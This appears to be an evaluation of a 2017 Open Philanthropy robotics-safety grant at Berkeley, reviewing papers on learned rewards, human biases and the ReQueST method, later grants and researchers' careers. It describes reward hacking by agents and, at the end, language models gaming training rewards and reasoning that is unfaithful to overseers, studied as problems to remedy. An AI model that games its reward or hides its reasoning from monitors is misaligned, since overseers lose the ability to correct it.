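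In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Rohin Shah, Noah Gundotra, Abbeel and Dragan studied errors in the demonstrations. People can be short-sighted or overconfident, and a robot that assumes they act perfectly may infer the wrong reward. The researchers tried to learn the demonstrator's biases and reward together, using simulated people in small grid worlds. A robot that started by assuming people are close to optimal earned 86.4% of the maximum reward on average, compared with 67.0% for one that assumed perfect behaviour throughout and 79.7% for one that assumed random mistakes.

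Almost all of the gain over assuming perfect behaviour came from demonstrators who made random mistakes as well as having a systematic bias. When demonstrators had only a systematic bias, the two methods did about equally well. Learning biases and rewards together without the near-optimal starting assumption earned just 2.6%, so data alone was not enough to separate what these simulated demonstrators wanted from how badly they pursued it.

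*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) also credits Open Philanthropy, but it is about cooperation between people and AI agents, so it is less closely related to the proposal.

| Paper | Professor | Other funders credited | Closest part of the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Both | Nvidia, National Science Foundation (NSF) | Learned rewards |
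| Bobu and colleagues, both versions | Dragan | Air Force Office of Scientific Research (AFOSR) | Learned rewards and human oversight |
| Zhang and Dragan | Dragan | AFOSR, NSF | Learned rewards and human oversight |
| *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* | Dragan | AFOSR | Remedies for misspecified rewards |
| *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* | Dragan | AFOSR, NSF | Learned rewards |
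| *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* | Dragan | NSF | Human interaction, loosely |

The list is probably incomplete, especially for Levine's laboratory. The last two papers are the hardest to trace to the 2017 award because both acknowledge feedback from researchers at CHAI. The paper on human biases could also have been funded through Abbeel, who had his own Open Philanthropy grant by the time it appeared. The connection is stronger for the papers on physical corrections, which tested ways for people to guide a robot arm, as Levine and Dragan had proposed, but CHAI's grant could have paid for them too.

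## Work under other funders, later grants and the same questions in 2026

In 2018 and 2019, Levine and Dragan also wrote at least four papers together that do not name Open Philanthropy in their acknowledgements. Siddharth Reddy, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, co-wrote all four. One deals with reward hacking more directly than any of the papers that credit Open Philanthropy.

### Correcting a reward before the robot acts

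A robot can hack a learned reward as well as a hand-written one, because a reward model trained on ordinary behaviour may give high scores to strange behaviour that nobody has labelled. A person can find such errors by labelling what the robot does as it acts on its current reward model, but then the robot has to do something dangerous before anyone can mark it as dangerous. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019), Reddy, Dragan and colleagues proposed ReQueST ("reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization"), a method that shows the person imagined behaviour instead.

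The first step needs no user. The agent acts at random, and a model learns from the results how the world starts out and how each action changes it. This model gives any sequence of states and actions, τ, a probability:

p(τ) ∝ p(s₀) × p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

In the second step, the software uses the model to generate imagined sequences, and the user labels each move in them as good, neutral or unsafe. Several neural networks learn to predict the labels, and their averaged predictions give the reward:

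R = P(good) × R_good + P(neutral) × R_neutral + P(unsafe) × R_unsafe

In a navigation task, Reddy and colleagues set the three values at 1, 0 and −10. A move with an 80% chance of being good and a 10% chance of being unsafe then scores 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, so the agent would do better to stay put. In a racing game, they used 10, 0 and −1 to stop the car from driving too cautiously. The same move would then score 7.9. Part of the reward therefore still depends on an engineer's judgement.

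The user and the software repeat this step until the user is satisfied with the reward model. The agent starts work only after that, using the model of the world and the learned reward to plan its actions.

The method depends on imagining useful sequences. The software looks for the sequence that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

J measures how useful the user's labels would be, and λ sets how realistic the sequence has to be. In an invented example, a bizarre sequence has a usefulness of 5 and a probability of 0.001, while a more ordinary one has a usefulness of 2 and a probability of 0.1. The bizarre sequence scores higher when λ is 0 (5 against 2) but lower when λ is 1 (−1.9 against −0.3).

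Reddy and colleagues used four versions of J, each of which produces a different type of query:

| Query | Purpose | Example from the racing game |
|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted reward | Find behaviour that the reward model wrongly rates as good | The car drives down the road and takes a turn |
| Lowest predicted reward | Collect examples of unsafe behaviour, which is rare in ordinary data | The car leaves the road as fast as it can |
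| Greatest uncertainty | Settle cases where the neural networks disagree | The car slows down at the edge of the road |
| Greatest novelty | Cover behaviour unlike anything labelled so far | The car stands still |

Disagreement between networks is different from a prediction of even odds. If one network predicts a 90% chance that a move is good and another predicts 10%, the average is 50%, and a label would show which network is wrong. If both predict 50%, the average is the same but they don't disagree, so the software selects other moves for labeling.

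A query for the highest predicted reward might show the delivery robot tipping out its container and racing to the door. The user would label the tipping as unsafe without the robot having to spill anything in reality.

### How well ReQueST worked

The navigation task took place on a flat map with a goal and a trap. During training the agent started in one corner, far from the trap. In the test it started in the opposite corner and had to go around the trap to reach the goal. Reddy and colleagues compared ReQueST with two methods that used only feedback on real behaviour in the training environment. In one, the agent followed the current reward model, and in the other it moved at random.

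ReQueST learned to recognise all of the unsafe states without the agent entering any of them, and the finished agent stayed out of the trap. The other two methods did not learn to recognise any unsafe states. Their agents never reached the goal, so their 75% failure rate apparently counts only the trips that ended in the trap.

The task also produced a small case of reward hacking. The first demonstrations led up and to the right towards the goal, so the early reward model predicted even higher reward past the goal in the same direction. The first queries chosen for the highest predicted reward were therefore in the far corner. After the simulated user labelled them as neutral, later queries were in the goal.

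The queries for the highest reward exposed the error, but the other three types could apparently have corrected it without them. When Reddy and colleagues removed each type in turn, accuracy in the navigation task fell only without the uncertainty queries. In the racing game, removing the queries for the lowest reward hurt performance most, since the car rarely left the road without them.

The navigation task was also easy for ReQueST. The researchers programmed the rules of movement by hand instead of having the model learn them, and they let the software generate queries about any point on the map. They described the set-up as a sanity check. When they tested the agents from the original starting corner, ReQueST did no better than the other methods and sometimes did worse. It outperformed both in the racing game, where training and test conditions were the same, but only with queries that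 stayed realistic.

The queries are also limited to situations the model of the world can produce. In a third test, the reward model learned from handwritten digits from 5 to 9 and then had to classify 0 to 4. ReQueST did well, but its image model had been trained on all ten digits and so could produce the missing ones. A delivery robot's model could not simulate a spill without data on spills, and collecting that data by acting at random could mean spilling a lot of liquid. Reddy and colleagues suggested using records of past failures or safe demonstrations by experts instead. They also pointed out that one model of the world can serve many tasks, so any accidents in collecting the data would not have to be repeated for each task.

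All the users were simulated, and they labelled behaviour according to the true reward. Real people would sometimes make mistakes, especially with unrealistic scenes, and Reddy and colleagues acknowledged that users may be unable to judge very long or complex tasks. ReQueST was a promising answer to the proposal's third question, about remedies, but the paper did not include the physical robots or human users that Levine and Dragan had planned.

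The only funding named in the acknowledgements is an NVIDIA Graduate Fellowship, which supported part of the work. Reddy did the research as an intern at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Two DeepMind researchers, Shane Legg and Jan Leike, were co-authors.

### Other joint papers and the grant's influence

The other three papers all credit the same National Science Foundation and Air Force grants, along with Berkeley DeepDrive, an industry-backed research centre on campus. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) explains some human errors as sensible actions based on wrong beliefs about how the world works. Twelve people playing a moon-landing game seemed to underestimate gravity. They crashed less often when software worked out what they expected each action to do and then produced that effect.

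In *SQIL*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2019) trained agents to imitate an expert without learning a reward function. An agent received 1 point for matching the expert's action in a situation the expert had faced and 0 for everything else. In a racing game that began with the car turned sideways, agents trained this way scored 375 on average, while agents trained to copy the expert's actions directly scored −45.

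*Scaled Autonomy* (Swamy, Reddy and colleagues, 2019) describes a method for helping one person supervise a fleet of robots. Software recorded which of four simulated robots a person chose to control, then made that choice for the person in a fleet of twelve. In a study with twelve participants, the fleets performed significantly better with this help than without it. The researchers also tested the method on three small physical robots, with one of themselves as the operator. The work is close to the proposal's plans for human oversight and used real robots, but other funders paid for at least part of it.

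These papers make it harder to tell whether the 2017 grant drew Levine and Dragan into safety research, because they could evidently work together on closely related problems with other funding. They might have written much the same papers if Open Philanthropy had turned them down.

But acknowledgements are a poor measure of a grant's influence. The professors had promised some of their own time, and their discussions with students about reward hacking may not show up in any paper's list of funders. A grant can also support a student who comes up with an idea but writes it up later on a fellowship, and the paper may then credit only the fellowship. Acknowledgements can also overstate a grant's influence, since a credited paper might have appeared without it.

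A change of direction that the professors attributed to the grant would be better evidence. It would be more informative in Levine's case than in Dragan's, since she was already writing about off switches and uncertain objectives in 2016. ReQueST is especially hard to interpret. The grant could have prepared the group to work on reward hacking, but the internship alone could explain the choice of topic, because DeepMind had its own safety researchers.

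### Later grants to CHAI and Dragan's lab

Open Philanthropy also supported related work at Berkeley through grants to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit that provides services to university research groups. The first came three months before Levine and Dragan's award. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Core Support and CHAI Collaboration* (2017) describes a grant of $403,890, partly for contractors and part-time staff to help CHAI. Universities often struggle to spend money flexibly on technical and administrative help, whereas BERI could more easily hire a web developer or research engineer.

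Open Philanthropy separately recommended $200,000 over two years to Berkeley for research by CHAI's graduate students and postdocs. This supplemented the 2016 grant that launched the centre, and Dewey was again the grant investigator.

Some time after November 2022, Open Philanthropy also recommended $35,000 to BERI for a retreat where members of Dragan's lab would discuss risks from advanced AI. Of all these grants, this one best fits the 2017 goal of bringing younger people into the subject, because it was for the whole lab, whatever each member was researching. It suggests that Open Philanthropy still saw a need for such discussions at least five years after the first award.

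Open Philanthropy made a larger gift of $775,000 to the InterACT Lab in February 2025 (*UC Berkeley — InterACT Lab*, 2025), and recommended a further $59,400 for the lab through BERI. It probably split the funding because of the difficulty with university spending that it had described in 2017.

The two grants total $834,400, or about 58% of the 2017 award. Their public descriptions give no term, so their yearly funding cannot be compared with the 2017 award's. The descriptions cover the lab's work only in general terms, as enabling AI agents to work with and around people, and do not link the money to the project with Levine. The new support shows that Open Philanthropy still thought well of Dragan's lab, but it is weak evidence about the 2017 project because the funder by then had seven more years of her work to judge.

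### Where the researchers went

Dragan is Director of AI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind and an associate professor at Berkeley, according to her profile at the safety research organisation FAR.AI. Her connection with DeepMind goes back at least to ReQueST.

She also explained why she works on safety in *Anca Dragan*, an undated Future of Life Institute profile. It lists only her Berkeley post, so it probably predates her role at Google. She was "highly skeptical" that current progress would lead to general AI soon. But she thought existing methods did not let designers avoid harmful side effects, which could be catastrophic for society even with narrow AI tools. Dewey's case for funding safety research relied much more on the chance of transformative AI within two decades. Dragan could therefore share Open Philanthropy's research priorities without sharing its forecast, which is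 another reason to doubt that the grant changed her mind about what mattered.

Levine later co-founded Physical Intelligence, which develops AI models for controlling robots. This work continues his earlier research on robots that learn from experience, but better learning does not by itself make a robot's objective safer.

At least two of the younger researchers on the credited papers stayed in AI safety. Rohin Shah, the first author of the 2019 paper on human biases, works on Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who worked with Dragan on inverse reward design and on combining separate rewards, leads the Algorithmic Alignment Group. Open Philanthropy recommended $30,000 over three years for the group through BERI. The funder hoped to encourage careers like these in 2017. But both men had close ties to CHAI as students, and Hadfield-Menell was publishing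 on AI safety before the award, so the project with Levine is unlikely to be the main reason for either career.

### Reward hacking in 2026

Researchers now study reward hacking extensively in language models, where it has become a practical problem in training. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, describe one remedy, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). Training rewards each step without counting what the system gains from it later, and an overseer approves steps that seem likely to help in the long run. For the delivery robot, pouring takes extra time at first and saves time only later, when the robot can move faster. MONA would not reward the robot for that saving, so training would give it no incentive to pour unless the overseer approved. The method can prevent such multi-step hacks even if the overseer would not have spotted them, but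 it would not remove the incentive for a hack that is rewarded immediately.

The proposal's fourth question, whether simple cues reveal the problem, also has a partial answer. Shah and Farquhar argue that models need their written reasoning to complete difficult tasks, so the reasoning should be an informative cue to misbehaviour in those tasks. On easy tasks the reasoning is often unfaithful, because a model can reach the answer without it. Even on difficult tasks, the reasoning only helps if people can understand it, so their team has developed a framework for judging when developers can train it directly without making it much harder to read. Levine and Dragan had planned to look for simple cues in robots' physical behaviour, where there may be no written reasoning.
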